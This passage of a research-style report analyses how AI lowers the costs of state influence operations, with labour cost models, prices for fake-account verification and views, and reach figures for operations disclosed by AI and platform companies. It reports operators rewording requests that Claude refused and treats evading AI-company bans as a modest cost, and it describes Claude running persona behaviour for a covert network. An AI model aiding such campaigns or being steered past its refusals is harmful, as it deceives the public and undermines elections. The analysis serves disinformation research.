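| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | Posts one person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
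| α | How many times faster it is to obtain and review a draft than to write a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| c | Price of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | About $0.01 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 | Varies |

The wages and posting rates come from press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a later Russian group with apparent links to it. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The estimate of reviewing speed is less reliable, because Musser had to base it on studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code.

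At the midpoints, an employee who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs about 36 cents per post. The same employee can review 90 AI drafts in an hour. Generating the drafts costs 90 cents, for an hourly total of $6.37. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, the operation gets 67.5 posts at 9.4 cents each. That saves 27 cents per post, or 74 percent, and $2.7 million over a campaign of 10 million posts.

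In addition to using midpoints, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges. The average saving on the same campaign was about $3 million, with a 95 percent range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some states work at this scale. Musser estimates from Twitter's disclosures that accounts tied to each of three states, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had posted more than 10 million tweets by the end of 2021.

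Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point, the usable share at which AI becomes as cheap as writing by hand:

*p = 1 ÷ α + cL ÷ w*

At the midpoints, the break-even share of usable drafts is about 19 percent. Musser's average is higher, at 25 percent, with a 95 percent range from 12 to 51 percent, because some of his random draws include slow reviewers. If reviewing a draft takes half as long as writing a post, at least half of the drafts must be usable to break even. Averaged over the full ranges, the formulas give a break-even point of 24.5 percent and a saving of $3.06 million, consistent with both of his published averages.

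These figures date from 2023, and AI models have become more reliable since then. Even GPT-3 stuck to the intended argument in 16 of 18 propaganda articles, in an experiment that Musser cites. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Most complied with plain requests for British election disinformation. The 2,340 people who judged the results mistook the output of most models released since 2022 for human writing more than half the time.

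A usable share of 95 percent is therefore a reasonable assumption for 2026, at least for routine posts, but it may be too high for the most extreme material. For instance, Anthropic reports that Claude refused when the coordinator at the Central African station asked it to name real people as militants.

The price of a 2026 model hardly affects the result. Wages already made up 86 percent of the cost in the worked example, so even free generation would save little more. A price of zero gives the largest saving that any real price could allow:

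| Assumption | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 36 cents | None |
| 75% usable, 1 cent per draft | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| 95% usable, 1 cent per draft | 7.5 cents | 80% |
| 95% usable, free drafts | 6.4 cents | 82% |
| 100% usable, free drafts | 6.1 cents | 83% |
| 95% usable, free drafts, a person checks one in ten | 0.6 cents | 98% |

If a person reviews every draft at the midpoint speed, the operation can save at most 83 percent, however good or cheap the model becomes. To save more, it has to stop checking most of its posts, as in the last row, and nearly all of the unusable 5 percent is then published unnoticed. DC Weekly seems to have accepted that risk, and the operators of the Bangladeshi system probably did too. Musser thought in 2023 that full automation might already suit campaigns that only aim to distract people, because the quality of each post matters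 little in such campaigns.

Estimates of how much automation saves depend on whether they include human review. Williams and colleagues estimated the cost of ten news articles a day at $4,500 a month, based on the $15 or so that one Chinese content firm charges per article. The same volume cost 30 cents a month through Google's Gemini and $9 with an open-weight model on a rented computer. Neither AI figure includes human time. If a reviewer earning $5.47 an hour spent five minutes on each of the 300 articles, the monthly bill with Gemini would rise from 30 cents to about $137. Nearly all of that would be labor, though the total would still be 97 percent less than $4,500.

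Bans by AI companies only slightly reduce the savings from automation. Musser assumes that getting around a ban takes between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, which costs $6.84 on average. At that rate, the 29 accounts in Bangladesh would have cost about $200 to set up. An operation can also switch to an open-weight model. If that model is 90 percent as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

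Building their own models looks uneconomical for governments, though Goldstein and colleagues had suggested they might do so. Musser finds that if training a model costs $4.6 million and the alternative is to adapt an open-weight model cheaply, the training pays off only after about 410 million posts.

His cost model counts only money, so it probably understates the benefits by leaving out the better grammar and more varied wording that AI can offer. But it probably also overstates them by assuming that an organization wants to cut costs. A government department whose status depends on the size of its staff might prefer to keep its writers.

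### Why a whole campaign saves less

An operation has to pay for more than writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing their posts. The operation may also have to pay for ads, influencers, managers and rent.

If content takes up a share *s* of a campaign's budget and becomes free, the same campaign costs 1 − *s* of what it did, and the old budget can pay for 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much. Output per dollar can therefore rise to at most 1.25 times its old level if content was 20 percent of the budget, and five times if it was 80 percent.

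This formula assumes that more posts need proportionally more accounts, paid placement and staff attention, and it is a fair guide when they do. But some work doesn't grow with output, since a manager can approve a theme once whether 50 or 5,000 posts follow. An operation can therefore produce many more posts than the formula predicts if it pushes them all through the same accounts to the same readers.

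Few budgets allow this calculation. One of the fullest belongs to Africa Politology, a former Wagner Group influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. All Eyes On Wagner's *A New Chef in the Kitchen* (2026) cites leaked documents that put the branch's budget at $7.2 million for ten months of 2024, or $720,000 a month. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) gives the same sum in rubles but converts it to $8.6 million, apparently at a later exchange rate.

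In August 2024 the organization paid $340,000 for 516 articles, posts and videos across Africa and Latin America, or about $660 each. The documents don't separate writing from placement, but most of the money must have paid for placement. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* lists payments of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya, far more than the $15 the Chinese firm charged to write an article. Forbidden Stories also found that South African influencers received an average of $150 for each post on X, about 400 times what it costs to write a post by hand in Musser's example.

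If writing and producing each of the 516 items cost $100, a generous estimate, content came to $51,600, or about 7 percent of an average month's budget. Making it free would then raise output per dollar by at most 8 percent. Africa Politology also had 98 staff by May 2024, some of whom must have written material. If their pay raised content's share of the budget to 15 percent, the gain would still be only 18 percent.

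This organization has begun to use AI. Anthropic linked the coordinator at the Central African radio station to the organization. Forbidden Stories reported that in May 2024 the organization had set aside nearly $100,000, partly to keep that station running. The station still needs this kind of funding even though Claude can write its scripts.

The Internet Research Agency's American department probably spent a high share of its budget on content. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017), citing the Russian outlet RBC, put the department's total expenses at $2.3 million. About $120,000 went to promotion on social media and $80,000 to American activists over two years. The total fits the annual funding of about $1 million that The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed* gave for the department.

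That leaves $2.1 million, or 91 percent, for everything else. Most of this was probably pay, since 90 people earning $1,000 a month would have cost $2.16 million over two years. The total probably excludes overheads the department shared with the rest of the agency, such as rent.

Only part of the 91 percent went to content. The same money paid managers and covered new proxy servers whenever Facebook blocked an account, and the operators spent part of their time running accounts and messaging people. If half of the 91 percent went to content, content's share of spending was 46 percent, and free content would have multiplied output per dollar by 1.8, compared with 11.5 if all of it had gone to content.

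Content is also not quite free while people still review it. The last column of this table uses the 82 percent saving from the cost model, with 95 percent of drafts usable and no charge for generating them:

| Operation and assumption | Content share | Multiplier if content is free | Multiplier if content is 82% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Politology, $100 per item | 7% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Africa Politology, with in-house writers | 15% | 1.18 | 1.14 |
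| American department, half of other spending is content | 46% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| American department, all other spending is content | 91% | 11.5 | 4.0 |

The content shares are rough, but the difference between the two operations is too large for that to matter much. Africa Politology mostly bought access to other people's audiences, and AI does little to make that cheaper. The American department mostly paid its own staff to write and post, so it had far more to gain from AI.

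The smallest operations may have the most to gain. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to offer influence services.

For someone working alone, the main constraint is time, and writing could easily take up most of it. If writing takes 80 percent of that time and AI does all of it, the person can produce five times as many posts in the same hours. This helps explain how one person in Kenya could imitate a crowd. But Anthropic placed that operation in Category One because it found no sign that the posts had spread beyond the network's fake accounts and a few local influencers.

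## Creating and maintaining fake accounts

Fifty AI-written posts need accounts to publish them, and those accounts need upkeep long after they are opened. In the power cable example, the schoolteacher persona has to stay consistent from month to month. If she teaches in a fishing town in March, she can't complain about her office job in June. When the platform removes her account, its replacement starts with no friends or posting history.

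Work reports from a Chinese contractor show how much of the job is maintaining accounts. The contractor's staff drafted and polished the reports with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The staff wanted to establish credible accounts, attract followers with appealing images, and keep the accounts running for as long as possible despite platform enforcement. One report dealt only with Facebook and called for personas with believable daily lives.

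### Who decides what an account does

At the Internet Research Agency, operators decided what their personas would do one comment at a time. Simple bots don't need these decisions because they follow a fixed rule, such as reposting everything from a given account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a system that replaced some of the operators' judgment. A business that sold influence operations to clients used it to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, given the persona's politics and the client's aims. It also wrote replies in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures.

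Clients in several countries still supplied the aims, and the operator created the personas, with Claude's help, and gave each one its politics. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though that may mean little more than commenting on their posts. None of the content went viral, but the operator wanted steady, long-term engagement, which takes a lot of staff time when people do it.

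The Malaysian election platform that Anthropic reported in 2026 was about ten times larger, but it seems to have relied less on a model's judgment. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to about 1,000 fake X accounts, along with a fake news site, invented dossiers on an opposition politician, and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It used Claude to build dashboards that ran the accounts and counted their likes and views. Software also prepared new accounts before they were used.

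A person still chose whom to promote and how many artificial views to deliver. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account, or about 1,000 from each fake account. A script can deliver those views with little need for a persona. People also had to sell the service, and they reworded requests that Claude refused.

The Chinese contractor had automated less. OpenAI called its campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" because the accounts blamed AI data centers for Americans' rising electricity bills. The staff probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. Posing as American workers, students, mothers and investors, they asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But they had ChatGPT extract usernames, add links and format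 data for worksheets, which suggests people were still moving material between tools.

A second Chinese cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", criticized American trade and technology policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The users ordered short comments in bulk and specified that cartoons should show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected these accounts to others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. Those accounts do not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the operation probably had another source of writing.

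Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a more automated business in Israel. Its software connected an AI model to clusters of fake accounts, which posted relevant comments on the posts of the network's main accounts to make those accounts look popular. This task is easier than the one Claude performed in 2025 because it doesn't require judging which strangers are worth answering.

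| Operation | What AI or other software did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Influence-as-a-service, 2025 | Chose each persona's reactions and wrote its comments | Set up the personas and supplied the clients' aims |
| Malaysian platform, 2026 | Prepared and ran about 1,000 accounts and tracked the results | Chose targets, set the number of views and sold the service |
| Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | Wrote comments, made images and supplied code | Requested the material, set strategy and produced work reports |
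| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | Wrote comments in batches and drew cartoons | Chose the topics, quantities and restrictions |
| Israeli business, 2026 | Wrote and posted supporting comments | Created the main brands and chose messages for each country |

The oldest of these cases delegated the most judgment, and the Chinese teams were still ordering comments in batches a year later, so the cases don't show steady progress toward autonomy. The number of accounts is a poor measure of an operation's autonomy, because a fixed rule can run 1,000 accounts as easily as ten.

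AI has made it much easier to keep a persona consistent. Every network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. A Russian network aimed at Armenia made videos whose characters matched the accounts' AI-generated profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort. Another Russian network invented a think tank and gave its nonexistent analysts photos, biographies, research articles and videos of them talking, but its Facebook pages had only about 200 followers.

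### What an account costs

An operation can buy registration, the first step, very cheaply. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers rent them out to receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and others, introduced an index of these vendors' prices.

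The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers more than 500 platforms. Its researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. According to the index's *Methodology*, a script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. It uses only four or five vendors at a time, chosen partly because their data are open, so it may miss private deals.

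The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta (presumably Facebook) | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
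| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. These prices cover only a text message, not a finished persona, and the message doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent of the time with another.

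In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price also rose by 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, with no similar rise for Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increase, though election-season scams could have the same effect. Both messaging apps reveal a user's phone number, so an impostor needs a local one, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can pass as American. Even after the increase, a Telegram verification cost about a dollar.

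Fake engagement was already cheap before AI agents arrived. An earlier NATO-affiliated study cited in the index found that €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, the million views for Malaysia's prime minister would have cost about €110. A comment cost 450 times as much as a view, perhaps because a person or a program had to write it.

Some suppliers produce far more accounts than any known influence operation needs. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they looked established. Meta classified them as accounts intended for scams. But a Russian-backed network that targeted France and West and Central Africa seems to have obtained some of its profiles from account farms, so influence operations can buy from similar suppliers.

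### How many accounts platforms remove

Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or 12 million a day. Its automated systems found 99.9 percent of them before any user complained. The quarterly total had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion over the previous year. These figures exclude the millions of attempts the company blocks each day during registration. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* adds that the company detects millions more accounts "often within minutes after creation."

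Very few of those accounts are connected to influence operations. Many belong to spammers, and Meta's definition also covers a personal profile for a pet. The 99.9 percent is a share of the accounts that Meta acted against, so it leaves out those it missed. In a report for the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5 percent of Facebook's daily active people in the same quarter, up from 4 percent in the previous one, so many fake accounts evidently last longer than a few minutes.

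Influence networks are tiny by comparison. In its August 2026 report, Meta gave account totals for 12 of them. The Israeli business had 1,259 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and none of the other 11 networks had more than 111. The median for all 12 was about 35 accounts, few enough for one or two people to run by hand. Some of these networks also had accounts on other platforms.

Google has also removed some much larger networks. It closed 1,763 YouTube channels belonging to one China-linked network in April and another 5,090 in May, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). It also closed 505 channels in April and 224 in May from a network linked to a Russian consulting firm. The totals don't show whether Google missed thousands of the China-linked network's channels in April or the network replaced the closed channels within weeks.

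Neither company's takedown figures give the typical age of the accounts, and the scattered evidence on lifespans varies widely. One Chinese unit lost nearly 200 accounts within days. The X accounts that spread the false story about ChatGPT data dated from late 2025, and X had apparently suspended all of them by June 2026. Some pages in a Russian network aimed at Hungary had existed for months before the campaign began.

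The best-documented contest between a platform and an operation is Meta's with Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta links to the Social Design Agency and a state-linked organization called ANO Dialog. By late 2024 the campaign had largely stopped building personas on Meta's platforms and was placing ads in bulk through disposable accounts. Meta says it usually blocks these ads before anyone sees them. The activity stopped in late January 2026, then returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Meanwhile, the same organizations started smaller campaigns that used local news brands and invented people. One of these campaigns had 14 accounts, seven pages and about 1,300 followers. Enforcement seems to have pushed the organizations back toward work that takes more care per account, although Meta is judging its own defenses.

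### Labor, money or defenses

A rough cost model shows how automation changes the balance. The monthly cost of keeping *N* accounts active is:

*monthly cost = N × (u + (30 ÷ T) × (v + s))*

Here *u* is a month's upkeep for one account, *T* is an average account's lifespan in days, *v* is the price of a successful verification, and *s* is the labor needed to set up a persona. Suppose an operation keeps 1,000 American accounts and pays $5.47 an hour, the midpoint in Musser's cost analysis. Each account needs half an hour to set up and ten minutes of attention a day, though both figures are guesses. A successful verification costs $1.24, the American average of 26 cents divided by the 21 percent success rate of a vendor that charges for every attempt.

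| Who does the setup and upkeep | Accounts last 90 days | Accounts last 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | $28,700 a month | $67,100 a month |
| Software | $400 a month | $12,400 a month |

The second row leaves out the cost of the software and the AI model, so the real savings would be smaller. Automation makes the total cost depend much less on wages and much more on how quickly platforms remove accounts. Wages are most of the cost when people do the work, and faster bans raise the total by a factor of 2.3, compared with a factor of 30 when software does it.

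Money is still not a serious obstacle for a state. Even $12,400 is less than 2 percent of what Africa Politology, the Russian influence organization, spent in an average month of 2024. The greater loss is time, because a persona that lasts three days can't become a familiar member of a fishermen's group, however little its replacement costs. An operation can buy an older account, but the account won't come with acquaintances who trust the persona.

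An operation's need for fake accounts depends on what it uses them for. The Russian-backed network in France and Africa had only 14 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, yet about 184,200 accounts followed its pages, which it promoted with $21,400 of ads. Some followers may have been fake, but another hundred personas would probably have added little. Doppelganger needs accounts only long enough to place an ad, so fast detection can defeat it almost completely. An operation built on relationships is limited by how many of its accounts survive.

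The labor view was right that AI would let a few people run many more accounts. Its larger prediction was thousands of personas active for years, and none of these cases is a confirmed example. That is weak evidence against the prediction, since takedown reports only include accounts that somebody caught. Goldstein and colleagues also thought varied wording could make propaganda harder to discover. So far, varied wording has not protected the networks Meta removed, because Meta found them through their behavior, technical traces and connections, which are hard to hide completely even with AI.

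Low account prices support the reach view, because operations that mainly lacked accounts could have bought thousands more for a few hundred dollars without waiting for AI. But Simon and Altay's argument about limited attention doesn't explain why Doppelganger's ads fail, since most fail before they can compete for attention.

According to the access view, people would keep control of aims and strategy, and they did in all five cases. The view is less informative about the routine decisions that Claude made for 100 personas in 2025. Meta calls platform defenses a bottleneck and reports that human and organizational limits still prevent full automation. As of August 2026, it had not seen AI agents used extensively at scale, and it considers defenders' present advantage "likely not indefinite."

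## Reaching a real audience

For a few hundred dollars, an operation can buy thousands of accounts but not many readers. If the reach view is right, operations that automate their writing should gain little audience from the extra output, and most large audiences should belong to channels that already had them. The available figures are better suited to testing the second prediction, because testing the first requires audience counts from before and after an operation adopts AI, and those are scarce.

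### Sixteen operations on the Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic published four reports in 2026 that together describe 16 influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described four in February, its June report added the two Chinese campaigns about data centers and tariffs, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered one more in August. Anthropic described the other nine in September.

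| Operation | Category | Main channel | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio station | Four | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Anthropic |
| "Trolling Stone", in defense of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Four (low end) | Argentine news sites | OpenAI, February |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles about Africa | Four (low end) | African news sites | OpenAI, February |
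| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Three (top end) | X and Telegram accounts, some very large | OpenAI, February |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank run partly from Russia | Three (low end) | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | OpenAI, August |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Three | Channels on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa and other platforms | Anthropic |
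| Bangladeshi fake news system | Three | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | Two | Its own fake news sites and X accounts | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | Two | Fake X accounts and a fake news site | Anthropic |
| MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Two | Its own broadcast and social media outlets | Anthropic |
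| Kenyan posts | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on X | Anthropic |
| Tech and Tariffs | One | Fake X accounts | OpenAI, June |
| Data Center Bandwagon | None given | Fake X accounts | OpenAI, June |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | None given | Fake accounts on many platforms | OpenAI, February |
| Russian state-media desks | None given | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Anthropic |

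None of the 13 rated operations got past Category Four. The three that reached it did so through a radio station or established news sites. That is partly true by definition, because Category Four requires mainstream coverage, but none of the three got that coverage because posts by fake accounts spread until journalists noticed them.

The two operations that placed articles in news outlets had little success on social media. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. No Bell's largest known page had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. Both operations used ChatGPT for their articles as well as their social media posts, so access to a capable model doesn't explain why only the articles succeeded.

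Category Three is harder to interpret, since an operation's category is a poor guide to how many people saw its material. Anthropic assigned it to the Bangladeshi system because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although investigators found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI assigned it to the Burke Institute partly because of some signs that real people were paying attention. The MEK, whose outlets include satellite television and shortwave radio, stayed in Category Two because its material circulated only through its own media and amplifier accounts.

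### The Chinese unit and Rybar

Two cases in OpenAI's February report include counts. In the first, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". One update recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The effort had a claimed 300 operators in one province.

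OpenAI could not verify the record, but a unit reporting to its superiors has little reason to understate its results. OpenAI's own searches also found very small audiences. In the unit's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most-viewed image on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108. Posts on X typically had no engagement.

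The 0.3 percent figure still needs some care because most posts by ordinary people would also fall short of 300 shares or comments, and the record has no comparison group. The record also doesn't show whether real people did the sharing, and the unit's fake accounts could have supplied some of it.

The figure is also compatible with the labor view. If every post has the same small chance of success, ten times as many posts would bring ten times as many successes, or up to 1,500 instead of 150, and automation would be well worth having. Under the reach view, the success rate will fall as output rises, because the new posts compete for the same readers. Investigators would need the unit's success rate at two levels of output to tell which view is right, and the record has only one.

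The second case compares posts that came from the same prompt. Rybar is a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for comments in batches, and accounts with no declared connection to the network then posted many of them. One prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most-viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

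One post therefore had about 2,600 times as many views as another that the same model wrote in response to the same prompt, so access to AI can't explain the difference. OpenAI thinks the follower counts are the most likely explanation, as the reach view would predict.

Six posts aren't enough to prove it, though. They weren't randomly assigned to accounts, so the largest account may have got the best one. They also differed in wording and perhaps in timing, and X's ranking system may favor large accounts for reasons other than their followers. Even the link between followers and views is loose, since the large account had about one view for every four followers and the small one had one for every 15. Some of the views or followers may be fake. A proper test would assign posts to accounts at random and repeat this over many batches.

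Rybar's sales plans suggest what its staff expected to spend money on. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that included paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify content. The user also asked for help with a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organize large events. The most ambitious project was estimated to cost up to $600,000 a year. At the 9.4 cents per post in Musser's worked example, that would buy more than six million posts, so writing was very unlikely to be the main expense. OpenAI found no sign that any of these plans had led to activity on the ground.

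### Audiences that already existed

The four people who used Claude for Russian state media could rely on the outlets' existing audiences and did not have to find their own. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor wrote in Spanish for Sputnik's Latin American readers. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one piece went on air. Other output went to Sputnik Africa and RT's English-language newsroom.

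Sputnik and RT are openly Russian, but part of this work was deceptive. The desks passed claims through a chain of outlets to make the claims seem independently confirmed. Among its September cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media, including the FM station in the Central African Republic, distributed the content.

This supports the reach view's claim about where audiences come from, but it doesn't show that AI made any audience larger. RT would have filled the same airtime without Claude, and Anthropic couldn't determine what share of the outlets' output had involved its model. A well-known name doesn't guarantee readers either, since one matching post on a Sputnik-linked Telegram channel had only about 2,000 views.

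### Views in the elections of 2026

The numbers are much larger for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents scandals about politicians and spreads them through fake news sites, videos and influencers. According to Ukrainian intelligence, cited in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a Russian military intelligence unit paid for the operation's servers and the AI tools that produce its stories. Storm-1516 also hires real actors and then alters their faces with AI.

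Before Armenia's parliamentary election, Storm-1516 ran dozens of smear campaigns against Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and his government. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined 15 of these campaigns on X in detail. The 475 posts in those campaigns had 149.5 million views, or about 315,000 each, but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and replies, or one for every 850 views.

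View counts were also a poor guide to which stories people reacted to. A claim that the government would hand over territory had 24.1 million views and averaged 434 interactions per post. A claim about Pashinyan's wife and another man had 7 million views but averaged 751 interactions per post.

Few of those views can have come from Armenian voters reading in their own language. English accounted for 91 percent of the posts, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concluded that the aim was to shape how outsiders saw Armenia. Another DFRLab study, listed in its *Latest Publications*, found that before the vote, Armenian media were resilient to Russian-origin content.

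A false story about the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar followed a similar pattern. It claimed that Magyar's ex-wife had written a book accusing him of abusing children and animals, though no such book exists. According to StopFake's *Grok’s automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation*, one Russian-language post and one in Spanish each passed a million views. X's automatic translation helped the Russian post spread, so some Hungarians may have read it in their own language without the operation having to pay a translator. Magyar still won the election, but his win doesn't show how many votes the story lost him.

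Two weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, Storm-1516 released two fraudulent videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), a month-old account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 suspected bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of them. The threat-intelligence company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the two videos within 24 hours. The large accounts probably brought in most of the views, but NPR gives no view count from before they posted.

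View counts like these are easy to fake. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. The posts included AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to attack Democrats. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), US intelligence attributed the celebrity campaign to Russia.

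All 149.5 million Armenian views would have cost about €16,600 at the NATO-affiliated study's price of €10 for 90,000 fake views. They may not have been bought, since people scrolling past without stopping could also explain the low rate of interaction. But a view count alone is very weak evidence of an audience, and in these elections it is often the only large number available.

### AI-made channels that did find viewers

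Commercial channels are harder for the reach view to explain. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic presenters and automated narration. The channels imitated news reports about world politics, sometimes adding invented events, and together had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers. Even if half of the views came from bots, the audience would be far larger than any that the 16 operations in the table appear to have built from scratch.

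In American politics, a video business's "ghost creators" similarly reached millions of viewers with almost identical attacks on Democrats, Tani (2026) reported in *Paid actors, AI writing*. The New York Times found at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok. Several had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had over 500,000 views, according to Media Confidential (2026), a blog that relayed the newspaper's findings. Trump reposted at least one of them.

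An AI advertising entrepreneur quoted in The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 and that one person could easily run the accounts. TikTok called the accounts spam and saw no sign of a covert influence operation, though it remains unclear who was behind them.

Simon and Altay's argument that AI does little for unknown sources therefore seems too strong when applied to attracting viewers, though it may still hold for winning their trust. The channels' owners had an advantage over most influence operations because they could make whatever people wanted to watch and drop what failed. An operation meant to stop an undersea power cable eventually has to talk about the cable, even if viewers would rather watch something else.

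That limit may not constrain operations much, since AI can now cheaply produce the kind of harmless posts the Internet Research Agency used to attract followers. The YouTube network already mixed fabricated events into ordinary-looking coverage. It is less clear whether viewers would stay if a channel kept returning to a sponsor's message. An operation that built a large channel with AI and then changed its subject would be much better evidence than another count of ignored posts.

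### What low engagement can miss

Some operations had little time to find readers. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network before it could build an authentic audience. The network's sites were publishing by September 11, 2025, and the earliest bans in Anthropic's report date from December, so they were online for at least eleven weeks. That is long enough for an article to spread by luck, but probably too short for an unknown news site to win regular readers.

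Low-quality content may explain some of the other failures. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* examined well-known campaigns from Russia, China and elsewhere and found that AI had helped them produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low. Better models could improve the content, but the Rybar posts suggest that quality is only part of the problem, since posts generated from a single prompt had hugely different view counts.

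Engagement is also weak evidence of persuasion, since people can share a story that only confirms what they already think. Researchers have to measure persuasion with separate experiments. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, but an operation can "reinforce beliefs." Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thought the last posts before the midterms were meant to stir up emotion and affect turnout.

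Linvill and a colleague, Patrick Warren, have instead tried to measure how far an operation changes what people talk about. They described their study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to Jackson and Hendrix in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). The study follows 11 invented Storm-1516 stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. Each story had a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used in connection with Zelenskyy before. The researchers could therefore take the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and compare the share containing that word before and after the story appeared.

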